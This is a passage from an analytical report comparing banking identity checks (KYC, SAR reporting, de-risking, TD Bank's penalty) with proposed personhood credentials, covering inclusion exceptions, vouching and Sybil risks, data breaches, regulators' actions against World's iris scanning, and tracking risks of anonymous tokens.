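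In November 2016, India's government cancelled the country's largest banknotes, and people had to deposit the old ones. Deposits in Jan Dhan accounts rose by more than half within weeks. The central bank worried that launderers were using poor people's accounts, so it temporarily limited withdrawals to 10,000 rupees a month for fully identified holders and 5,000 for the rest. Some of the money was surely the holders' own savings, so the rise doesn't show how much misuse there was. But the central bank could respond that quickly because banks could see the deposits, whereas an issuer of personhood credentials could not see how people used their credentials.

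Customers admitted on easy terms still have to keep their records up to date. Indian banks must update customer records periodically, and the Reserve Bank of India's *Updation/ Periodic Updation of KYC* (2025) acknowledged a large backlog, including in accounts that receive welfare payments. The backlog also included Jan Dhan accounts, according to Legality Simplified's *RBI directions for easing Updation/ Periodic Updation of KYC*. The central bank let local agents help with the updates. It also let low-risk customers keep using their accounts for up to a year after the due date, or until 30 June 2026 if that was later, as Republic World (2025) reported. A personhood credential that expires will need a similar grace period, or it will exclude the people the easy terms were meant to reach.

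### Permission to be lenient and a right to an account

International rules now push banks towards this kind of leniency. To support financial inclusion, the FATF amended its first recommendation on 25 February 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates standards and consults on guidance to better promote financial inclusion* (2025). Under that recommendation, countries should match their controls to the risk, and they should now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. In June the FATF issued new guidance to help governments and banks bring more people into the formal financial system through proportionate checks.

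The guidance isn't binding, so a rejected applicant can't enforce it. A bank may face a penalty for accepting a customer who turns out to be a criminal, but it usually loses only a small account if it turns away an honest cleaner.

The European Union went further and gave anyone legally resident there the right to a basic payment account, which covers deposits, withdrawals, transfers and card payments. The right, set out in Directive 2014/92/EU, explicitly includes people with no fixed address, asylum seekers, and people without a residence permit whom the state cannot expel. The bank must decide within ten business days of receiving a complete application and may charge no more than a reasonable fee. It can refuse someone who already has an account in that country.

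The directive also requires a bank to refuse an account that would break money-laundering rules, and it doesn't list the papers an asylum seeker may use. A bank can therefore accept that an applicant has the right to an account and still reject the evidence as too weak. Germany reduced this problem in 2016 by specifying that banks could accept the certificate asylum seekers receive on arrival. The European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, also advised that banks could accept weaker papers and compensate with account limits and closer monitoring.

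In January 2022 the authority reported that banks across the EU were still turning away whole groups of customers, including asylum seekers from countries the banks considered high-risk. The report relied largely on accounts from banks, customers and national regulators, so it is good evidence that this happened but not of how often. In 2023 the authority issued guidelines telling banks to consider offering limited services before refusing someone. A right to a personhood credential would probably also need a list of evidence that issuers must accept.

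### NIST's exceptions: referees and references

NIST handles exceptions differently, letting an applicant reach the ordinary assurance level by another route instead of giving them a weaker account. Under its standard, providers at IAL1 and IAL2 should offer a trusted referee, a trained person who can decide cases that the normal process can't. Temoshok and colleagues list people this could help, including disabled and homeless people, victims of identity theft, and anyone who can't get the required documents.

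A referee has some discretion. If an applicant's surname doesn't match official records, the referee can look at a marriage certificate. If no reliable record of the applicant exists, the referee can check whether their other papers agree with the strongest one. The provider must train referees to spot forged documents and signs that someone is coercing the applicant, and must test their skills every year. It must also record who the referee was, why the case needed one, what evidence they saw and what they decided.

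An applicant reference is someone who vouches for the applicant, such as a relative or a caseworker. The reference can confirm the applicant's name or address, explain that the applicant is homeless, or vouch for the whole identity when the applicant lacks documents. The provider must first verify the reference's identity to at least the level the applicant is seeking. It must also record the relationship and tell the reference about the possible legal consequences of a false statement.

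These routes address many of the failures that blind applicants described to Oommen and Sharma, because a person can help where an automated camera check has failed. But NIST only recommends them for adults, and they take staff time. They also give a dishonest insider more opportunity for abuse, since a referee's job is to approve people whom the normal process would reject. India deals with a similar risk by keeping a central database of exceptions, such as those for welfare recipients too ill or frail to pass an Aadhaar check. The database records which official approved each exception, and auditors review it.

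### When people vouch for one another falsely

Vouching through a social network needs no referee. To keep out clusters of fake members, SybilGuard follows chains of links outward from an existing member and from the newcomer, and accepts the newcomer only if the chains cross.

But one member who vouches carelessly can let in many fakes. In a network of a million members, SybilGuard could admit roughly 2,000 fake accounts for each link between a fake and a real member. SybilLimit, an improved version from 2008, cut this to about 10. An attacker who persuaded 100 real members to vouch could still get about 1,000 fake accounts.

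Persuading people to vouch for a fake account may not be difficult. In 2011 Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues ran about a hundred automated accounts on Facebook, and up to 80% of users accepted a friend request from a bot when they already had friends in common with it. People would presumably take more care over a formal vouch than a friend request, but those bots were far less convincing than today's AI systems.

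The method can also flag honest people as fake. Bimal Viswanath and colleagues showed in 2010 that such schemes essentially work by finding the close-knit community around a trusted member. A group of recent refugees who know each other well but know few locals looks much like a cluster of invented accounts. Vouching therefore works worst for some of the people who most need an alternative to identity documents.

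A limit on vouches per person doesn't stop false vouching if new members can vouch too. Suppose each member may vouch for two people a month, and one corrupt member starts inventing people who invent others in turn. The group triples every month, so after five months it has

3⁵ = 243 accounts.

If people admitted by vouching can't vouch for others, the same corrupt member adds only ten fakes in that time. NIST requires a reference to have passed a check at the same level, but that rule alone doesn't prevent chains of vouching, because someone admitted on a reference's word has also reached that level.

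Under the stricter rule, a caseworker who knows 300 people without papers would need more than 12 years to vouch for them all at two a month. An issuer could give a charity a larger allowance and check a sample of the people it vouches for, but then a corrupt employee at the charity could do as much damage as a corrupt employee of the issuer.

Penalties have a similar drawback. Proof of Humanity, an online register of people launched in 2021, can remove a member who vouched for a fake or duplicate person. This should make members more careful, but it may also stop them from vouching for a refugee they met last week.

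### A cap limits activity but can't make someone half unique

Like banks, a service can let weakly verified accounts do less. A forum might allow 20 posts a day from most members and two from someone who got in because a neighbour vouched for them. This works for posts and messages because two a day is enough for an honest newcomer but not for a spammer, who needs thousands.

Votes are harder. Suppose 10,000 people with strong evidence vote in a poll, along with 500 honest people with weak evidence and an attacker who has collected 2,000 weak credentials.

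| Weight of a weakly verified vote | Attacker's votes | Honest weakly verified votes | Attacker's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 50 | 2% |

The lower weight protects the poll as a whole, but it leaves 500 real people with a tenth of a vote each, and the attacker still outvotes them four to one. It can't separate honest people from the attacker because it applies equally to every weak credential.

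Moving up a tier later doesn't solve this either. When an Indian customer brings a voter card, the bank learns who owns the account and can search for other accounts under that name. But whether a personhood credential is unique depends on what other credentials the same person holds. If someone has two weak credentials and strengthens one, the other still works unless the issuer can tell that both belong to the same person.

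Marking a credential's tier as "weak evidence" also reveals to every website that the holder probably lacks ordinary papers, which in some countries suggests that they are an immigrant.

Porcelli's token scheme could avoid this problem. The issuer could sign 20 tokens a month for someone with weak evidence and 200 for everyone else, and make all the tokens look the same. Websites would then learn nothing about the holder's papers, and a false enrolment using weak evidence would give an attacker a tenth as many sessions as a normal one. This lower allowance is the nearest equivalent to a small bank account. But it would limit ordinary reading as well as abuse, so a refugee might run out of tokens halfway through the month.

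### One refugee, three systems

Take Samira, who has fled to Mexico without a passport. The country's migration institute has given her a registration card that shows she is there lawfully.

Since March 2022, Mexican banks have been able to take a refugee's details from this kind of document without also asking for a passport, according to *Resolución que reforma, adiciona y deroga diversas de las Disposiciones* (2024), a resolution from Mexico's finance ministry, the Secretaría de Hacienda y Crédito Público. Samira gives the bank her address and gets a level 2 account, which can receive about $1,500 a month, enough for many people's wages.

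She would do worse in India. She could open a small account with only a photograph and thumbprint, but relatives abroad couldn't send money to it. The account would also close after a year unless she had applied for an accepted document, and a refugee may not qualify for one. In the EU she would have a legal right to an account as an asylum seeker, but might have to argue with the bank about her card.

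At a provider that follows NIST's standard, the automated check fails because it can't find Samira in any record the provider trusts. If the provider offers a trusted referee, he meets her by video, examines the card, compares her face with the photograph and reads a letter from her clinic. Her caseworker, who has already passed an IAL2 check, vouches for her. Samira still needs an official number that the provider accepts, perhaps the one on the card. If the referee approves her, she gets the same IAL2 account as anyone else, without a reduced limit.

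Adler and colleagues suggest building personhood credentials on top of existing ones, such as digital driving licences. Samira has no licence, so in a scheme with several issuers she would need one that accepts other evidence. An iris scan would work if she can reach a scanner. Vouching might not work, because most people she knows arrived as recently as she did. An issuer that accepts bank accounts might take her new one, but it would be relying on a check that Mexico accepts only for small sums.

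If Samira gets the iris credential, a forum that accepts it will treat her like any other member, because the credential has no lower tier. But a citizen with a passport, a phone contract and many friends could enrol with four issuers and open four accounts, while Samira could open only one. The forum could limit the citizen to one account by accepting only one issuer, but if it chose the one that checks driving licences, Samira couldn't open an account.

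## Do identity checks lead to tracking?

Identity checks led to tracking in banking. Once a bank knows who owns an account, it can connect every later payment to that person, and American law requires it to monitor those payments and report some of them to the government. The designers of personhood credentials want a check that happens once and doesn't let anyone track the person afterward. Cryptography can provide much of that, but it doesn't control what an issuer keeps on file, what else a website asks for or what a later law requires.

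### How a payment reaches the government

American banks send the government two main kinds of report. They file a currency transaction report, or cash report, whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. They must generally file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they judge a transaction of $5,000 or more to be suspicious.

Suppose Ana sells her car for $12,000 in cash and deposits the money at her bank. The bank sends FinCEN a cash report with her name, address and taxpayer number, although nobody suspects her of anything. Two deposits of $6,000 on the same day would also trigger the report, because the bank has to add them up. If she spreads the deposits over a week to avoid the report, she commits a crime called structuring, even though she got the money legally, and the bank should file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The law forbids the bank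 to tell her about the SAR, so she gets no chance to explain.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs), about 13,000 a day, and 21.5 million cash reports, about 59,000 a day, for the year to September 2025. The number of SARs has risen every year since 2022, when it was 4.3 million. About 335,000 banks, casinos, money-transfer firms and others file reports like these.

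The reports go into a database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search. Users ran about 2.5 million searches through FinCEN's own tool in 2025. Federal agencies that have the data built into their own systems ran another 61.4 million, or 96% of the total. Outsiders can't easily tell what the large number means, partly because investigators may look up one name many times. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, nine federal agencies had agreements in March 2023 to download the data. FinCEN does not track what they do with it, though they must keep their own logs.

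The government can also send names to the banks. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, an agency that reasonably suspects someone of money laundering or terrorism can ask financial firms, through FinCEN, whether they hold an account for that person. In 2025 agencies made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and companies and got 64,259 matches, or about nine for each name. An identity check at a local branch can therefore help an agent across the country find the account.

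Inflation has widened this system without a vote. The U.S. Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never raised it. GAO calculated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have brought it to about $72,880 in 2023 and cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

*FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order requiring certain money-services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of as little as $1,000. In November 2026, however, FinCEN dropped a six-year-old plan to collect identifying details on many more cross-border transfers. *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the threshold stays at $3,000 instead of falling to $250.

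The U.S. Treasury may also raise the thresholds for both main reports. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to consider how long a bank has known the customer. That would reduce scrutiny of long-standing customers, but recent arrivals and people with a new first account would remain under closer watch.

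### What investigators get from the reports

Investigators say they rely on this data. The criminal investigation arm of the federal tax agency, the IRS (2026), searched it in 94% of its cases in 2025, and 11.7% of its investigations began with a report. From 2023 to 2025, its cases that used the reports had a 98% conviction rate and an average prison sentence of 42 months. At the FBI, 38.8% of active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to a SAR or a cash report, as were 15.1% of those into international terrorism.

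The IRS also defends the low threshold. In nearly half of the investigations it opened in 2025, the main subject had a cash report below $20,000. Many of those reports would not exist if the threshold had kept up with inflation.

These figures show that investigators use the reports, but not how many cases would have failed without them. Restaurant owners probably deposit a lot of cash whether or not they evade tax. The 98% conviction rate has no comparison group of similar cases without reports. The 11.7% is more informative because it counts investigations that a report started, though reports surely helped in some of the others.

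Financial firms filed about 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened only about nine million of them (5.4%) through FinCEN's portal. An unread report still puts a customer's name, address and taxpayer number in a government database. In an earlier review, GAO reported FinCEN's estimate that doubling both reporting thresholds would have reduced banks' cash reports by 65% and their suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. Police agencies resist such cuts, saying that they would lose intelligence and that their investigations would suffer.

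### Why bank records get so little constitutional protection

Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s made this system possible. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), a trade group, a bank, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged the Bank Secrecy Act. They argued that a bank keeping records on the government's orders acts as the government's agent, and so seizes its customers' papers without a warrant.

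The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. It held that keeping a record is not a search, because the government could get the record only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena. It also upheld the cash reports against the banks' objections. But it did not decide whether those reports violated depositors' rights, because none of the depositors who sued had said they made cash transactions above $10,000.

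The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned a Georgia man, Mitch Miller, whose rented warehouse caught fire. Firemen found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Treasury agents then subpoenaed his two banks, which handed over copies of his cheques, deposit slips and statements without telling him. He argued that the subpoenas were defective and that the court should exclude the evidence.

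The Court held, by seven votes to two, that he had no right to object. It reasoned that the records belonged to the banks and that he had voluntarily shown their contents to bank employees. A depositor, it said, "takes the risk" that the bank will pass the information on. This reasoning is known as the third-party doctrine. The Court called the banks' failure to notify him "unattractive" but attached no legal consequence to it.

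In 1974 the Court let the government require banks to keep records, partly because the government would need legal process to see them, but in 1976 it held that a customer can't use the Fourth Amendment to challenge that process. Congress softened the result with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which usually requires federal agencies to notify customers and let them object. That protection doesn't extend to SARs and cash reports.

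The Court was also judging a much smaller system, in which banks did not yet have to file millions of suspicious activity reports a year. The Court stressed in its 1976 opinion that the subpoenas were narrow, and it did not rule on wide-ranging inquiries into people's private affairs at officials' discretion.

Newer decisions have limited the doctrine for other kinds of data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026, when it held, six to three, that police conduct a search when they obtain phone location data from a company such as Google, even if the data cover only a short period (WilmerHale, *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). But neither decision expressly overruled the third-party doctrine, as Fallon (2026) points out. *Carpenter* left *Miller*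 in place, and a federal appeals court relied on *Miller* in 2022 to reject a defendant's privacy claim over his bank records, according to the case note *CA3*.

An issuer's enrolment file looks much like a bank record, since the applicant hands over the information voluntarily. A list of every website where Ana used her credential would reveal far more about her, and a court might treat it more like location data, but nobody can be sure of that in advance. It is safer not to keep the list, because then nobody can obtain it by subpoena.

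### A plan to replace the documents

Van Valkenburgh and Miers (2025), in *Tear Down this Walled Garden*, propose applying the same idea to banking itself. They wrote it for Coin Center, which lobbies for rules favourable to cryptocurrency. They argue that KYC stops very little crime, citing the same estimates that authorities recover well under 1% of criminal money. Meanwhile, every bank, broker and exchange collects its own copy of each customer's documents.

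They also worry about what governments do with financial records. In Xinjiang, they write, Chinese authorities used transaction data to find Uyghurs who had stopped buying alcohol or cigarettes, which the authorities treated as a sign of religious devotion. In 2022, Canadian banks froze, without a court order, the accounts of people who had joined a truckers' protest. A Canadian judge ruled in 2024, long after the protest had ended, that the government's use of emergency powers had been unreasonable.

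Van Valkenburgh and Miers accept that deterrence is a reasonable reply to their low recovery figures, but argue that the checks deter ordinary customers while serious criminals find another route. That may be true of the best-organised criminals. Still, the claim that the benefits are negligible is too strong, because more than one in ten IRS criminal investigations starts with one of these reports.

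Under their plan, an approved issuer would check Ana's identity once and give her a digital credential that she could take to any bank. The plan has five parts:

- open technical standards for the credentials;
- certification of issuers, with regulators approving their identity checks;
- a duty on financial firms to accept certified credentials, and protection from liability if they rely on one in good faith;
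- legal protection for people who write the software;
- a gradual move from full identity to proofs of single facts.

A zero-knowledge proof could eventually let Ana prove to a bank, for example, that she is not on a sanctions list without giving her name. Van Valkenburgh and Miers want the government to start the process because each firm would rather wait for a standard that everyone else already uses.

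The plan would greatly reduce the number of copied passports in bank files, but it is harder to reconcile with the reports. A bank could still notice odd payments on an account whose owner it couldn't name, but investigators look people up by name and taxpayer number. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to give up some of those searches or let someone recover the name when a payment looks suspicious, which would again create a file that thieves would want.

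### What happens to stored documents

Identity documents can do harm even if no official ever looks at them, because thieves want them too. A stolen password is easy to change, but a thief may be able to use a passport scan until the passport expires, and a date of birth never changes.

| Company | Disclosed | What thieves or leaks exposed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude Financial, a lender in Australia and New Zealand | March 2023 | About 7.9 million driving-licence numbers | A stolen employee login |
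| Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | May 2025 | Data on 69,461 customers, including images of identity documents | Bribed customer-support staff |
| Tea, a dating-safety app | July 2025 | About 13,000 selfies and identity photographs | An old, unprotected storage system |
| Discord, a chat service | October 2025 | Identity photographs of about 70,000 users | An outside customer-support firm |

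The Discord breach is the case closest to a personhood check. Some users had sent in a government ID to appeal a decision about their age. Intruders got photographs of these IDs through a company that handled support requests, not through Discord's systems. They claimed to have far more photographs, which Discord denied.

The Latitude breach shows the risk of keeping records for a long time. Besides the licence numbers, the thieves took about 6.1 million older records, most of them provided before 2013. Tea had told users it would delete their verification selfies, but it still had some from its early members. A system that never receives the document therefore protects users much better than a promise to delete it. South Korea's websites had the same problem with the registration numbers they collected for real-name checks.

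Bank reports about customers can also leak. In 2020 journalists published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports (SARs). The leak embarrassed several large banks. A SAR records only a suspicion, so some of the people named may have done nothing wrong.

A personhood credential would have prevented the Discord leak if it had let users prove their age or personhood without sending a photograph. Enrolment would still be risky, because an issuer that keeps copies of documents holds the files of millions of people in one place, which makes it a target for attackers.

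### Regulators' orders against World

World's way of recognising returning applicants is the iris, and data protection authorities have objected to how it collects and keeps that data.

| Place | Order | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Government suspended enrolment in August 2023; the High Court ordered deletion of the data in May 2025 | No proper impact assessment; cryptocurrency used to obtain consent |
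| Spain | Stop collecting, March 2024 | Complaints about poor information, data from minors and no way to withdraw consent |
| Portugal | Stop collecting for 90 days, March 2024 | Data from minors; poor information; no way to delete data |
| Hong Kong | Stop scanning faces and irises, May 2024 | Unnecessary collection; data kept for up to ten years |
| South Korea | Fines of about 1.1 billion won (roughly $830,000), September 2024 | Too little information about purposes and transfers abroad |
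| Bavaria, acting for the EU | Provide full deletion and erase some early data, December 2024 | No sufficient legal basis for some of the data |
| Brazil | Stop paying people for scans, January 2025 | Payment undermines free consent |
| Colombia | Close operations, October 2025 | No valid informed consent |
| Philippines | Stop processing, October 2025 | Payment undermines free consent; poor information |
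| Thailand | Stop and delete data from about 1.2 million people, November 2025 | Cryptocurrency offered in return for iris data |

The orders had different effects. South Korea let World continue after World made corrections. In Spain, World lost a court challenge and agreed in June 2024 to stay closed while the Bavarian authority finished its investigation. Brazil's regulator rejected World's request to resume payments and threatened a daily fine. World appealed the Bavarian order, arguing that its methods make the data anonymous, so data protection law should no longer apply.

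That last dispute matters for any biometric credential. No single computer in World's current system can read a whole iris code, but together the computers can still check whether an eye has enrolled before. White (2022), in *Is "acceptably non-dystopian" self-sovereign identity even possible?*, raised the more basic objection that a person who has met an Orb operator face to face is hardly anonymous.

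Deletion also conflicts with the credential limit. If World erases everything derived from Ana's iris, it can't recognise her when she comes back, and she can get another credential. To prevent that, World has to keep enough data to recognise her, which means it has not fully forgotten her. A scheme could delay deletion until the old credential has expired, but it would still have to keep that data until then.

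Almost all of these grounds concern enrolment, such as what people understood when they agreed, whether payment swayed them and whether they could change their minds. Zero-knowledge proofs protect people when they use a World ID, so they don't address these issues.

### What each party can still learn

Porcelli's Clear Human Web is a scheme of blind-signed tokens for people with European wallets. To find out how much the cryptography hides, he examines what different adversaries could do to its users.

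| Who is looking | What they can learn or do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One website | Which issuer signed the token; Ana's network address | Her name |
| Several websites together | Which visits came from the same network address | Any link through the tokens |
| A website and the issuer | When each person fetched tokens and when each token arrived at the site | Which token belongs to whom, unless the times give it away |
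| The state, if it runs the issuer or gets its records | Who enrolled and how often they fetch tokens; it can also revoke an identity record | Which sites they visit |
| An internet provider | Which addresses contact the issuer and which sites they visit | The tokens themselves |

The network address is the weakest point. Websites use this number to send pages to a visitor, and it often stays the same for days. If Ana visits a forum and a dating site from home, the two sites can compare addresses and guess that both visits came from one household, no matter what the tokens hide. Websites can already do this today. Tor, the anonymity network, removes the problem by sending traffic through several relays, but websites challenge Tor users more often than anyone else.

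Timing is the main risk when a website and the issuer share records. Suppose 50,000 people fetch tokens from the same issuer in a month. A token that arrives at a forum two weeks later could belong to any of them. But if a token arrives at 9:01 and only three people fetched tokens in the minute before, the forum and the issuer can guess that the visitor is one of those three. Ana's browser avoids this by fetching tokens well in advance.

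A dishonest issuer could also sign Ana's tokens with a key that it uses for nobody else, so that every token she spends can be traced to her. The scheme prevents this by having her browser accept only the key in a public list, which is the same for everyone. This works only if the browser checks the list.

The token also reveals its issuer. If each country has its own issuer, the token reveals to every site roughly where Ana comes from. This does little to identify a German on a large German forum, but it may identify the only Maltese member of a small support group.

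The state has more power than the other parties. If it only provides the identity record, it sees neither the enrolment nor the visits. But if it also runs the issuer, or obtains the issuer's records, it can match those records with its own register and learn who holds tokens. A list of everyone who wants to read anonymously could be dangerous in some countries, even if it didn't show what they read. A later version of the scheme, based on zero-knowledge proofs, would hide enrolment too, but wallets don't yet support it.

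Even in that version, the state could still revoke a person's access. If it cancels Ana's identity record, she can't fetch more tokens, though those she already has work until the issuer's key expires. If the key expires monthly, she would lose access to participating sites within a month. The state could shut her out because of something she had said under her own name, without knowing what she had read.

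Cryptography removes only part of the danger of tracking. It makes the most revealing record, the list of sites a person visits, very hard to assemble from the tokens. Hiding network addresses requires other tools, and the state still has the power to exclude people.

### Websites that ask for more

A website can undo this protection by asking for identifying information. Suppose a forum accepts Ana's anonymous token and then requires her phone number to create an account. The token worked as intended, but the forum can now identify her by her number. The forum may need the number for account recovery, or it may want it to sell advertising.

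In *Zero Knowledge Proofs Alone Are Not a Digital ID Solution to Protecting User Privacy* (July 2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued that zero-knowledge proofs don't stop websites from asking for more information than they need, asking too often or collecting network addresses and device details. Limiting those practices is left to law and to the rules that wallets and browsers impose.

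Age checks can enable tracking when nothing limits the data that websites collect. Porcelli cites a 2026 study of American states that require such checks, in which one company served more than 60% of the sites that verified age. The company often asked for a photograph of the person's face, a government ID and the name of the site they wanted to visit. With that information, it could build a list of who visits which pornography sites. A personhood credential, or a well-designed proof of age, would be a clear improvement.

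Better proofs may also lead organizations to demand proof more often. White's example is a criminal record check, which today takes an employer time and money. If anyone could get a cryptographic proof of a clean record in a second, clubs, conferences and online games might all start to require one. Each would learn only a yes or a no, but people with a conviction would be shut out of far more activities. A proof of personhood is less sensitive, because everyone is a person. The harm would fall on people who can't get the credential, who would have to explain themselves more often.

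Supporters reply that websites will not stay as they are. Adler and colleagues argue that puzzles no longer keep out capable AI systems and that strict identity checks are too intrusive for many purposes. If websites are going to demand something, an anonymous credential is better than a passport scan. This argument is persuasive for sites that would otherwise ask for documents, but much weaker for sites that now ask for nothing, where the credential would be an added demand.

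### Laws that widen a credential's use

Governments often find new uses for an identity system once it exists. Singleton (1999) gave Social Security numbers as an example in *"Know Your Customer" as Incoherent Privacy Policy*, her testimony against the first American KYC proposal. Officials promised in 1935 that the numbers would serve only to administer the payroll tax, but government and business now use them for many unrelated purposes. Singleton also noted that the IRS caught more than 500 of its agents looking through tax records without permission in 1995, and hundreds more in 1997 after new safeguards were introduced. She was arguing for the libertarian Cato Institute, but banks' use of Social Security numbers as identifiers supports her first point.

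The rules on banks' identity checks have also expanded. Officials have recently pressed banks to consider customers' immigration status, which had nothing to do with the checks when they began.

When a government widens access to bank records, investigators can search years of existing files. A personhood credential scheme that kept no record of visits would be better protected, because a new law couldn't recover past visits. The law could only change what happens from then on, for example by requiring issuers to include a traceable number in every new token. If the software is open to inspection, independent experts could detect such a change, and people could then object or stop using the credential. This protection depends on the credential being optional, because someone who needs it to reach their bank or doctor can't stop using it.

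Digital-rights groups want designers to rule out tracking from the start. In June 2025 the ACLU, EFF and dozens of other organisations and experts signed *No Phone Home*, a statement opposing digital identity systems that let an issuer learn when or where someone uses a credential, even if the issuer promises not to look. Van Valkenburgh and Miers include the same rule among their principles. Porcelli's scheme follows it when Ana visits a website, because the site checks a stored token without contacting the issuer. Her browser does contact the issuer to fetch tokens, but normally long before she uses them.

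### Do people believe the promise?

A private credential can still fail if people don't believe it is private. Ordinary users can't check the mathematics, and an app that reveals nothing about them looks the same as one that secretly reports on them.

Little research has addressed this so far. In *Verifying Humanness*, Sharma (2025) warns that misunderstandings and mismatched expectations could discourage people from using personhood credentials, and asks how people reason about privacy guarantees they can't check. For a related study in 2025, Ayae Ide and Tanusree Sharma interviewed 23 people in the US and the EU about whom they would trust to issue a credential, what evidence they would be willing to provide, and whether they preferred one central system or several. The interviews can show what worries people, but the sample is too small to estimate how many would enrol.

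Ide and Sharma asked participants to suggest designs, and the suggestions included regular biometric checks, credentials that expire and government supervision of issuers. These are sensible ways to make a credential harder to steal or sell, but some would weaken its privacy. A biometric check needs a stored face or iris scan for comparison, and a government that supervises issuers may be able to see their lists of members. People may therefore trust a credential more because of features that make it easier to track them.

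## Who answers for an issuer's mistakes?

Some of the people Ide and Sharma interviewed wanted governments to supervise the issuers of personhood credentials. Governments already supervise banks' identity checks, and when a check fails, the bank that opened the account usually has to answer for it. Nobody has settled who would answer for a false personhood credential.

### How banking assigns the blame

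An American bank must have a written customer identification programme as part of an anti-money-laundering programme that its board approves. Government examiners judge the identification programme as a whole more than its handling of any single account. Their shared manual, FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), states that a bank need not confirm every detail a customer gives and that minor weaknesses alone don't make a programme inadequate.

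A bank may also rely on another firm's check. For example, if Ana has a brokerage account and applies to a bank, the bank may use the broker's check instead of repeating it. Under *Recommendation 17* of the FATF's international standard, as published by its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, the bank keeps "ultimate responsibility" for that check and must immediately obtain the necessary information about her.

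American rules are more lenient toward the bank. When regulators adopted the CIP rule in 2003, they said they would not hold a bank responsible for the other firm's failure if the bank met the conditions for reliance in the eCFR, such as using a federally supervised firm. That firm would then answer to its own regulator. Under either approach, a supervised firm is responsible for the check, which may not be true of a personhood credential.

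### TD Bank's $3 billion penalty

On 10 October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to maintain inadequate controls. IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) describes several failures:

- The $18.3 trillion that the bank failed to monitor was 92% of its transaction volume from January 2018 to April 2024, and included most cheques.
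- One network put more than $470 million through the bank, mostly as large cash deposits into accounts in other people's names. It gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000 to keep the deposits moving.
- Five employees helped another network by issuing dozens of cash-machine cards, which the launderers used to withdraw money in Colombia.
- More than $5 billion moved through accounts after the bank had decided to close them.

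The bank also filed misleading reports. FinCEN found that in more than 500 cash reports covering over $400 million, the bank had failed to name Da Ying Sze, a launderer who often brought bags of cash to its branches.

Stricter identity checks on new customers would have prevented only some of this. The accounts had named owners, and corrupt staff could approve what an honest clerk would have questioned. An issuer of personhood credentials would face the same risk from its own staff.

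This happened largely because senior executives kept the budget from growing, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the bank knowingly spent about a tenth as much as its peers on these controls, and two of the managers in charge listed working within the flat budget among their accomplishments. TD neither admitted nor denied the parts of this account that went beyond its guilty plea.

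| Authority | Penalty | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $1.89 billion | An independent monitor for three years |
| FinCEN | $1.3 billion | A monitor for four years and a search for missed suspicious activity reports |
| OCC | $450 million | A limit on growth |
| Federal Reserve | $123.5 million | Better risk management at the parent company |

The OCC (2024) and the Federal Reserve Board (2024) announced the last two penalties. Some payments counted towards more than one penalty, so the total was a little over $3 billion, or about 16 months of the American bank's profit at its 2023 rate. The growth limit stops TD's two US banks from holding more than $434 billion in assets, according to TD Bank Group (2024).

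TD also spent $561 million on the repairs this year and expects to spend $350 million to $400 million next year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). Ni (2026) reported in *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme* that two former employees received prison sentences in July.

Supervision eventually made TD change, but slowly. Regulators and the bank's own auditors had raised concerns for years, and FinCEN had already penalised it in 2013. Yet the bank nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff only in the six months to May 2024, when the investigations were well under way. Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses* reports that American Express was also fined, over alleged failures to detect and report $13 billion of suspect activity over roughly a decade.

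### Why banks drop whole groups of customers

Large penalties can also hurt honest customers. Suppose an account earns a bank $20 a year, and a criminal customer costs it $50,000 on average in fines and legal bills. If p is the chance that an applicant is a criminal, the account is worth opening only if

$20 > p × $50,000,

which means that p must be below 1 in 2,500. If one person in 1,000 in some group is a criminal, the bank expects to lose $50 on each account and earn $20, even though 999 of them are honest. It could investigate each applicant, but that would easily cost more than $20. Refusing the whole group is cheaper, and this is called de-risking.

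Firms that send migrants' wages home are among the best-documented victims of account closures. In 2013 Barclays told many of them that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, a major channel for money to Somalia, which won a temporary court order and later settled. In a World Bank survey for the G20 in 2015, 28% of the money-transfer firms that replied, and 45% of their agents, said they could no longer get banking services. Affected firms may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could be lower.

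Charities mostly face delays. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported banking problems, usually slow transfers, higher fees or demands for more paperwork. Only about 6% had lost an account, but 42% said they sometimes carried cash when transfers failed, which is riskier for staff and harder for investigators to trace.

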